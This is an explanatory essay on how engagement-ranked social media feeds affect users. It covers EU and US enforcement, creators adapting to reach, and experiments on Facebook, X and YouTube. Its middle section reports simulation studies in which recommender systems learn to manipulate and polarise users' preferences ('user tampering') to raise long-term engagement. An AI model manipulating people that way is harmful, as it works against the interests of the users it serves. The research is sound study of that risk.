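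On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings accusing TikTok's "For You" feed of a harmful "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed supplies. Martin (2026) writes in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials told reporters they were "addressing a business model". The officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

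The Commission's reasoning is close to the theory of omitted factors. Pressing TikTok's "not interested" button may not change the feed, because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of the user's wish to see less of something, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* ("TikTok breaks the rules and leads users into 'rabbit holes', says the Commission"). The Commission also found that mixing in more varied videos didn't make the harmful ones much less frequent.

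The European Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos and rely more on what users say they want, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). This would remove a signal that grows when someone can't look away, but it would not make safety part of the feed's goal. A feed based on likes would still show more extreme dieting videos to a teenager who likes and shares them, and the teenager might also ask for them when given the choice. The Commission also suggested that TikTok test its algorithm regularly. Those tests could catch such cases if they measure harm as well as whether users get what they asked for.

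TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" in a reply that Teodoreanu (2026) reports in Romanian in *UE acuză TikTok că provoacă dependență* ("The EU accuses TikTok of causing addiction"). As of early November 2026, none of these findings was final. TikTok can inspect the Commission's evidence and respond to it, and a board of national regulators will give its opinion before any decision.

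The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue, or about $11 billion for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, if it reached the $186 billion that it reportedly hoped for at most in 2025. Whether a fine that size would change the company's decision depends on how much it gains by waiting. Tim described colleagues at Meta searching for 2% or 3% more revenue in the next quarter. A company that gained an extra 3% of revenue each year by leaving its ranking alone would collect 9% of a year's revenue during a three-year investigation, more than the maximum fine. The DSA also lets the Commission add periodic penalties, but only after it has issued a decision and the company has failed to comply.

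### Lawsuits in the United States

American states and families have gone to court seeking payment for past harm. In September 2026 TikTok avoided a trial by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether TikTok's design was unlawful, and other states can't rely on the case as a precedent.

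The lawsuits have been more useful for finding out what companies knew. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents, and KGI's researchers found these far more detailed about design and risk than the reports the companies wrote for European regulators. Documents from the American cases could therefore show whether a company's assessment under the DSA was honest.

Time limits and age limits are easier to enforce than a change in ranking, because a regulator can check them without understanding the algorithm. The EU plans to ban children under 13 from social media and to allow only limited, supervised use until 15. Such limits would reduce children's exposure to a harmful feed, but the ranking would stay the same for adults and for the people attacked in its posts.

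## How creators and users adapt to the ranking

Unlike a vase that a robot knocks over, the people a feed affects react to it. Publishers and politicians study which of their posts spread and write more like them. Users' tastes and opinions depend partly on what the feed has already shown them. A side effect can therefore grow for months even if the company doesn't change its objective or ranking weights.

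### What creators learn from their reach

Creators complained to Facebook about its 2018 ranking change, which made a significant comment worth 30 likes. Hagey and Horwitz reported that Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that the new ranking favoured divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to produce them. European political parties made similar complaints. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

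These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has turned nasty has some reason to blame Facebook. One team's estimate also can't separate the ranking's effect from that of other events in Polish politics. But the mechanism is easy to follow. A party's staff publish an attack, and the feed shows it to more people because it draws comments. The staff see the larger audience in their statistics and write the next post accordingly.

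Suppose that attacks reach 1.5 times as many people as positive posts, and that each week a political party divides its posts between the two in proportion to the reach each kind got the week before. The numbers are invented.

| Week | Attacks as a share of the party's posts | Attacks as a share of views in the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 77.1% |
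| 4 | 77.1% | 83.5% |

Nobody changed the weights during those four weeks, and no reader's taste changed either.

A chronological feed shows attacks in the same proportion as the party posts them, so the middle column also describes that feed. In week 1, a researcher comparing the chronological and ranked feeds would find that ranking raises the share of attacks by 10 percentage points. In week 4, the same comparison would show an increase of only 6.4 points, although both groups of readers now see far more attacks than either group did at the start.

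In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) makes a similar argument about false information. Most experiments test whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it. Clementson argues that ranking also affects what people write, because those who post learn what spreads, and that this gradually changes the supply of information for everybody. Ranking could therefore seriously damage the information people share even if its effects on individual readers are small or mixed. The article is a commentary and reports no new measurements. A direct test would be difficult because researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole community of writers and readers and follow what the writers did.

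There is better evidence that individual users learn from the reactions they get. William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). People whose outraged tweets had received more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. Two experiments with 240 participants in total supported this finding. Users in more ideologically extreme networks responded less to such feedback, so it may change relatively moderate users most. These rewards came from other users, but ranking affects how many people see a post and can therefore reward it.

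### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Adaptation can also defeat a measure meant to protect users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a major short-video platform encouraging users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users.

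In the group that got the reminders, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use of the platform rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for several weeks after the campaign ended and the platform stopped boosting the videos.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to evidence that the recommender lacked before the campaign. If it underestimated a user's interest in celebrities, it seldom showed that user celebrity videos, so it collected too little evidence to correct the mistake. When users responded to the campaign's reminders, the recommender learned from those responses and recommended more celebrity videos, so the campaign in effect trained it to keep these users awake.

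The researchers interpret the result as the discovery of a taste that users already had. That is hard to distinguish from a taste the videos created, because both lead to more viewing after exposure. They examined how users with different earlier exposure responded, partly to separate the recommender's learning from persuasion and novelty. Either way, a company that tests a safety feature for only a few days may miss how its recommender later uses the data. A reminder that appeared outside the feed, and that the recommender didn't learn from, would avoid this problem.

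### Making users easier to predict

A recommender rewarded over a long period may earn more by changing its users' tastes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone clicks on half the posts in a mixed feed. If the feed shows only partisan posts instead, they click on just three of the first ten, but this exposure shifts their tastes and they click on 70% of the rest. After ten posts, the partisan feed has 3 clicks and the mixed feed has 5. The two are level at 10 clicks after 20 posts, and after 100 posts the partisan feed leads by 66 clicks to 50.

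A system rewarded only for the next click wouldn't select the partisan posts, but one rewarded for total clicks over 100 posts would select them if it could detect the pattern, even without any concept of politics.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, warn that a change in the training method can expose such an incentive even when the objective stays the same. They tested this with a simple repeated game. A program that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point on the next turn. A program trained only on its current reward should therefore never cooperate.

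Simple training methods almost always gave that result. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate on the previous turn scored better and got copied, so cooperation often spread. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even without this selection. A system told to ignore the future therefore does not always do so.

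Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that each recommended article increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users visit more often when the top article suits them. Selecting the best recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This faster change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Moving the programs between separate environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the simple game but not in the news simulation. A company that runs several rankings for months and keeps the most successful one is doing a similar kind of selection by hand.

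Accuracy can also improve because the less predictable users leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 users in two groups, of 495 and 505. In each round, members of the smaller group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation and members of the larger group have a 50% chance. Anyone who gets none leaves, and the newcomers who replace them resemble the users already there. On average, the smaller group shrinks to about 470 after one round and 445 after two, and it eventually makes up only a small fraction of the platform. The share of users who get a recommendation rises from 45% towards 50%, although the platform serves neither group any better.

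Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied changes within individual users. They simulated users whose tastes could move around a circle and who chose more predictably at some points than at others. They tested one recommender that maximised immediate engagement and another that used reinforcement learning (training by rewards over a series of actions) to maximise long-term engagement.

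| What the researchers measured | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by users' current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Value of the same choices, by users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement, but the value of its recommendations, judged by users' original tastes, was slightly below zero. It had moved most users to one part of the circle. The short-term recommender, which had no reward for planning ahead, also moved them in that direction, but less far. When the researchers penalised the long-term recommender for such shifts, engagement fell to 5.28 and the value by original tastes rose to 6.21.

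People can change their tastes for good reasons, so a low score by someone's original tastes doesn't prove harm. Someone who has learned to enjoy opera might be glad their tastes changed. Carroll and colleagues accept this and also judge the results by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. The long-term recommender again did worse by that measure, at −1.09 against 2.01.

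In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of maximising long-term engagement. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but the next political article is likely to appeal only to Alice.

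Users' opinions affect the recommender's reward but don't appear in its data, and its recommendations can change those opinions. A recommender can exploit this by trial and error, without representing what anybody believes. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early political recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new opinions succeeded more reliably.

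All these demonstrations of systems benefiting from changes in their users come from simulations, whose designers decided in advance how recommendations could change people. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". None of this research shows that a deployed recommender has learned to make its users easier to predict. The sleep-reminder experiment involved a deployed system, but the researchers concluded that the system had learned users' tastes rather than changed them.

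The sources also disagree about how widely platforms use reinforcement learning, the riskier kind of training. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to adopt it, whereas De Pasquale and colleagues describe it as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. If De Pasquale and colleagues are right, this limited use may be one reason nobody has found user tampering on real platforms, and the risk could grow as companies optimise for longer-term results.

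### A model of drifting opinions

De Pasquale and colleagues also give a simple model of how a feed and its user's opinion can reinforce each other. It has three quantities:

- x is the user's opinion on one topic, from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour).
- r is the stance of the recommended post, on the same scale.
- Engagement is proportional to x × r.

After each post, the user's opinion moves part of the way towards it:

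new x = (1 − α) × x + α × r

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each post influences the user. The feed shows a post with r = 1 if the user's opinion is above 0.5, and a post with r = 0 otherwise.

Suppose α is 0.2 and the user starts at 0.6, mildly in favour. The first post moves them to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. The table compares this feed with one whose second post is more critical, with a stance of 0.3.

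| Post | Opinion before, agreeing feed | Engagement | Opinion before, mixed feed | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.604 | 0.604 |

With the agreeing feed, the opinion keeps moving towards 1 and engagement rises with it. Someone who starts at 0.4 moves towards 0 instead, so two people who began 0.2 apart are 0.59 apart after three posts. (The engagement formula breaks down for the second person, because it gives a score of zero when somebody strongly against a topic sees a post that agrees with them. A scale from −1 to 1 would avoid this.)

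The critical post reduces engagement twice. The user engages less with it, and it makes their opinion milder, so they also engage less with the next post. A feed that maximises engagement in this model would therefore never show it.

To slow the drift, De Pasquale and colleagues make the feed choose a random stance with probability ε. Random stances average 0.5, so a user above the midpoint is drawn on average towards 1 − ε/2 instead of 1. If a fifth of posts are random, the user ends up around 0.9, short of the extreme but still far from 0.6, and long-run engagement falls by about 19%, from 1 to 0.9 × 0.9. If half the posts are random, opinions settle around 0.75 and engagement falls by about 44%. Many random posts will bore the user, so a feed could lose less engagement by choosing posts that offer a different view but match the user's other interests.

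The weight on engagement matters as well. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study feeds that reward engagement but penalise extreme opinions. Their model has many users and topics, but a version with one user is enough to show the main idea. Let 0 be a neutral opinion, with positive and negative numbers for the two sides, and suppose the feed chooses r to maximise

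score = E × x × r − P × x² − C × r²

Here E is the weight on engagement, P the penalty for extreme opinions and C the penalty for extreme recommendations. For any given opinion, the best recommendation is r = E × x/(2C). Substituting this into the formula gives

score = x² × (E²/(4C) − P)

If P is greater than E²/(4C), the score falls as the user becomes more extreme. If the penalty is smaller than that, the score rises, which rewards ranking that polarises the user. With P and C both equal to 1, this happens when E exceeds 2. Because E is squared, a company that doubles the weight on engagement needs four times the penalty for polarisation to keep the same protection.

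The researchers prove that opinions in the full model can grow without limit when the penalties are too weak. Real opinions don't, but the model has no upper bound. A longer version, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), classifies the ways such an objective can fail. In some cases no recommendation policy achieves the best possible score, and in others a policy that is optimal by its own objective still lets opinions become unstable.

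Real users resist drift in ways the simple model omits. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to keep their preferences from changing too much, and cites surveys in which users reported making such strategic choices. Even a modest attachment to one's original opinion limits the drift. If the user who started at 0.6 gives that starting opinion a weight of 0.1 at every step, and their current opinion a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.8, they settle at about 0.87 rather than 1.

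In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) simulated 600 users and 50 creators who adapted to their audiences. When the feed always favoured the creators closest to each user's opinion, users formed separate clusters around creators. When it instead targeted the average opinion of people within three links of the user in the social network, clustering fell sharply and satisfaction remained high. At six links, satisfaction was much lower. But the model defines satisfaction as closeness between a user's opinion and the posts they see, so the results don't show whether real users would be satisfied.

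The engagement formulas have the same problem. They assume that people engage only with posts they agree with, which is the weakest point of these models. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes engage with posts they find offensive or enraging, and the replies that Epstein and colleagues recorded on X were almost uncorrelated with users' values.

Changing this assumption can reverse the result. Suppose the user at 0.6 engages most with the post furthest from their opinion. The feed then shows a post at 0, which moves them to 0.48. The furthest post is now at 1, which moves them back to 0.584, so a feed that maximised engagement would keep this user near the middle.

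That is also hard to believe, because it assumes that people move towards posts that enrage them. If enraging posts instead push people away by the same proportion, a post at 0 moves a user from 0.6 to 0.72, and a second moves them to 0.864, so they reach an extreme faster than they would with a feed that agreed with them. The model can therefore predict moderation or polarisation, depending on what people engage with and whether hostile posts attract or repel them. Only experiments on real users can settle those two questions.

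## Political effects measured in feed experiments

Experiments on the political effects of feeds differ mainly in what they change. Some researchers have switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it, and others have switched it on for people who had avoided it. Others left the algorithm running and moved particular posts up or down. On YouTube, researchers have altered the list of recommended videos or had automated accounts follow the recommendations. People often treat all of these experiments as tests of whether "the algorithm" polarises users, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the results.

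### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics work with its own researchers to study Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random sample of consenting users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the rest with the usual algorithmic one. Their study, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the policy school at Guess's university.

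Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more untrustworthy ones. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feed did not significantly change users' affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge. The estimated effect on affective polarisation was below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size.

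Because the chronological feed changed several things at once, some effects may have cancelled out. Fewer insults could make people less hostile, while more politics and more falsehoods could make them more hostile. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a commentary by Solomon Messing, cites another result from the study's supplement, that Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. Switching the ranking off may therefore have made feeds both more civil and more one-sided.

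Two sister experiments each changed a single ingredient, so cancellation is a less likely explanation for their results. One reduced what people saw from like-minded sources, and the other removed reshared posts. Guess discusses both in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* They ran over the same three months, and each again found an effect on affective polarisation below 0.03 standard deviations. (Removing reshares did leave people knowing less about the news, by 0.07 standard deviations.)

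Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, wrote that the findings expose the limits of changing a feed's algorithm to depolarise people. That seems right for changes of this kind, but a feed could have helped polarise people in the past even if changing it now doesn't reverse the damage. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* includes the same caveat.

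### What Meta changed during the trial

Facebook's algorithmic feed was unusual during the 2020 trial because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The 2023 paper didn't report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue that these changes altered the feed that Guess and his co-authors compared with the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of the changes.

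The criticism applies most directly to the finding on misinformation. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, which readers could take to mean that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from falsehoods.

By a rough calculation, the emergency changes might explain about 9 percentage points of that 41% gap. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length had 59. Bagchi and colleagues found a 24% drop, but it began on 3 November and so overlapped with only the last 51 of the trial's 91 days. If the emergency changes caused that drop, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 68 untrustworthy posts, for a gap of 32%. Had the drop lasted the whole trial, the ordinary algorithm's figure would have been about 78, for a gap of 22%.

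Either way, the ordinary algorithm still does better than the chronological feed on this measure. But the estimate is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that election falsehoods may have surged after the vote, in which case the 24% figure understates the effect of the changes.

Science, which had published the 2023 paper, ran the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial and a reply from the original authors, Courthouse News reported. The 2023 paper had acknowledged that results might differ "if a different content ranking system were used". Bagchi and colleagues consider this caveat insufficient because the ranking in the comparison group changed during the study.

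Random assignment still gave the researchers two comparable groups of people, but the dispute raises doubt about whether the algorithmic group's feed was representative of Facebook in a normal year.

For polarisation, that doubt is hard to resolve. Some of the emergency measures aimed at stricter moderation of inflammatory posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. If they made the algorithmic feed calmer than usual, then leaving it made less difference than it would have in an ordinary month, and the null result applies to the calmer feed. Nobody outside Meta can correct for this, because the company hasn't disclosed the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

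Meta said it could not suppress the findings, but it was closely involved in shaping the questions, methods and design, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but companies don't register algorithm changes, so a company could in principle improve its feed while it knows researchers are studying it. Bagchi and colleagues raise this possibility but don't show that Meta did it. They also cite claims by Facebook employees that the company later dropped the emergency safeguards for the sake of growth.

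### Switching the algorithm on

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues used this choice to test the effects of switching the algorithm on and off without X's cooperation. The survey company YouGov recruited active American users. The researchers randomly assigned each user to a feed and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

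About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the study. Of these, 1,841 moved to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. Of those who had been using the chronological feed, 580 moved to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Moved to algorithmic feed | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
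|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

(The effects come from unrounded figures. The policy priorities are issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.)

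All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is. But the sizes are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump investigations. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right.

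An index combining affective polarisation and partisanship changed by −0.004 standard deviations when researchers turned the algorithm on and by 0.002 when they turned it off. The estimates were precise enough that a large average change over seven weeks is unlikely.

Switching the ranking off had no effect, and a small sample can't explain this. That part of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other, so a reversal as large as the original shift should have shown up clearly.

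### Why switching off didn't undo the effect

The most likely explanation is that some users follow strangers whose posts the algorithm has shown them, and keep seeing those accounts' posts after the algorithm is turned off.

Gauthier and colleagues first compared X's two feeds, using a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts each participant would see in each. X's algorithm raised the share of posts from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3% and cut the share from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones.

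The researchers then looked at the accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the study. People who had moved to the algorithmic feed were more likely than those who stayed on the chronological one to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts.

The last check compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithmic feed, which show what they would see if they switched back, with those of people who had never switched. The feeds of those who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. Long-term users of the algorithmic feed have presumably gone through the same process already, and switching the algorithm off does not remove the accounts they followed while using it.

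The researchers randomised the feeds but not the accounts people followed, so they can't show that following conservative activists caused the change in opinion. The content checks also rest on fewer people, because only 599 ran the extension at the end.

The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in serious news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality. People who deliberately avoid an algorithm may respond to one differently from people who never thought about it.

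### Engagement or the owner's politics

The shift to the right could be a side effect of pursuing engagement or the result of a deliberate preference at X. The experiment tested the whole algorithm at once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), favours the side-effect explanation. He argues that the algorithm promotes whatever is highly engaging, which on X in 2023 happened to be conservative content. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so popularity clearly had a large influence. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

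The researchers, however, say their results may depend on the platform owner's preferences, among other things. If Quattrociocchi is right, the same engagement goal could push users to the left in a country where left-wing posts draw the most likes. Repeating the experiment in such a country would test that.

Among Americans, the effect seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly. X's ranking also raised conservative material from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' feeds, but their views barely changed.

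### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes the ranking of thousands of posts for many different reasons. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reranked only posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour, because they thought these posts were the most likely to make people dislike the other party.

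The experiment ran on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants and no involvement from the company. A browser extension sent the posts in each participant's feed to a language model, which identified the hostile ones while the page loaded. The extension then moved these posts down for some participants and up for others.

Participants who saw less of this material felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point feeling thermometer, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

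Ten days of re-ranking had a two-point effect, equal to about four years of national change. According to figures from Iyengar and colleagues, the average American's gap in feeling toward the two parties grew by about 0.48 points a year from 1978 to 2016. A feeling that changes in ten days may change back just as quickly, so the comparison doesn't mean that re-ranking undid four years of change.

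An expert consulted by Science Media Centre Spain urged caution because the participants already had feeds full of politics and the researchers measured short-term effects during the most heated part of a campaign. People who see little politics online would see fewer hostile posts to begin with, so the effect on a typical user in a quiet year is probably smaller.

The opinion models in the previous section left open whether hostile posts drive people apart or draw them together. In this experiment, exposure to such posts made people colder towards the other side, so they seem to drive people apart. However, the experiment measured feelings about a party rather than the opinions on a topic that the models describe.

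Earlier attempts to reduce hostility by showing people more content from the other political side had mixed results. Piccardi and colleagues note that one large field experiment found that this exposure reduced polarisation, while another found that it increased polarisation. The tone of the posts could explain some of the difference, since a reader might see either a reasonable argument or an insult from the other side. A feed that counts both simply as exposure to the other side would miss this distinction.

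### Altered recommendations on YouTube

Critics of YouTube describe two ways its recommendations might polarise viewers. In a "filter bubble", the site keeps offering videos that agree with what the viewer has just watched. In a "rabbit hole", the videos also get more extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both with four experiments on American adults, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

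The researchers recruited 8,883 people, including 7,851 for the first three experiments, which were on filter bubbles. They excluded people who took part repeatedly or didn't engage with the site at all, which left 6,044 in those experiments. Of these three experiments, one dealt with gun control and two with the minimum wage.

The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations. Each participant watched a first video and then chose the next from a list of four, watching up to five videos in all. Some participants got balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue, while others got slanted lists, with three on the same side as the video they had just watched. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

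The slanted list changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Policy opinions hardly moved. The researchers measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect changes as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. Almost every difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moved moderates who began with a conservative video by 0.05. Affective polarisation didn't detectably change.

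These results are less informative than the large sample suggests, because the slanted list changed so little of what people watched about the minimum wage that few people would expect it to affect anyone's politics. Each participant made at most four choices, so the difference of 12 percentage points comes to about half a video, and the 6-point difference among liberals comes to about a quarter of one.

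The fourth experiment applied a stronger treatment to 1,032 people, who could no longer choose their videos. Some watched a sequence about the minimum wage that became steadily more extreme, while others watched one that stayed at the same level. The escalation had no detectable effect on opinions. Moderates' opinions did differ modestly depending on whether they watched liberal or conservative videos, so the method could detect persuasion.

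Liu and colleagues also found little sign of rabbit holes in the real recommendations they collected. After an extreme video, YouTube tended to suggest slightly more moderate ones. But they collected these recommendations without a personal viewing history, and they cite a study suggesting that history matters. Haroon and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated accounts and found that YouTube's recommendations became modestly more ideological for accounts with partisan histories.

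### Following the recommendations with bots

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) took viewing histories into account by using the browsing records of nearly 88,000 people from 2021 and 2022. Several bots first watched the videos that one person had watched, so that YouTube treated them alike. One bot then kept copying the person's real choices, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between that bot and the others shows the effect of the person's own choices.

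On average, the bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the people they had copied. The difference was greatest for people who watched the most partisan material. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while YouTube's homepage adjusted more slowly.

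Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, said that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, presents this result as further evidence against the idea that algorithms drive political dysfunction.

Her headline somewhat overstates the result. The bots show that YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than the choices of partisan viewers, who also reach videos through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. But they don't show what those viewers would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything, because earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the bots copied. This can happen, as when X users began following new accounts after seeing the algorithmic feed.

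This study also measured only exposure, not attitudes, because it used bots. Both YouTube studies date from after 2019, when the company changed its recommendations, so they would not have detected a serious rabbit-hole problem before then.

### How the results fit together

Each of these experiments tested a slightly different question, so they contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. The Meta and X trials both switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it, and neither found a significant political change. Only the X trial also switched the algorithm on, so nobody knows what would have happened if Facebook users had been given it for the first time after years with a chronological feed.

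The results on hostility are harder to reconcile. Re-ranking hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party, but turning the whole algorithm on or off didn't, even on the same platform. This may be because the two changes remove different amounts of hostile material. Based on the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, switching to the chronological feed would remove only about a sixth of the hostility in a person's political tweets.

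If a re-ranking that removed nearly all hostile posts makes people 2 points warmer, and the effect is proportional, removing a sixth of them would make people about a third of a point warmer, which a study could easily miss. The one-sixth figure comes from a different year and a small survey, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the findings. A trial could check it by measuring hostile posts and feelings in the same users under several strengths of re-ranking.

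Some experiments that take people off a platform altogether have found political effects. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and reported a fall of 0.16 standard deviations in an index of political polarisation. However, a large part of that fall came from a question about which party's point of view the news had helped people to understand, and someone who stops reading Facebook naturally sees less news that favours their own side. The study found no significant change in its two measures of affective polarisation.

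The choice of outcome also matters for the shift to the right on X. If the average Democrat is at 2 on a ten-point scale and the average Republican is at 8, a feed that moves everyone half a point to the right leaves the parties 6 points apart, and a researcher who measures only that distance will report no effect. If the feed moves only Republicans by the same amount, the distance grows to 6.5. A platform could therefore shift a country's politics in one direction without making it more polarised, so a null result on polarisation doesn't rule out political influence.

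### What short trials can't detect

Average effects can hide large changes in a few people. If a feed raised hostility by a full standard deviation in 1% of its users and did not affect anyone else, the average would rise by 0.01 standard deviations, well below what the Meta trial could detect. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on a small and highly susceptible group, and doubt that researchers can recruit enough people to find such a group. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this evidence about whether feeds radicalise a few individuals.

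A short trial can miss a slow change even when the change affects everybody. Boxell and colleagues (2022) estimate that affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, which is less than 0.03 a year. Participants in the Meta trial reported their feelings after about six weeks on average. At the national rate, polarisation would grow by about 0.003 standard deviations in that time, a tenth of the trial's margin of error. The trial couldn't have detected a change that small, even if Facebook had caused all of the national growth and leaving its algorithm reversed it at the same speed.

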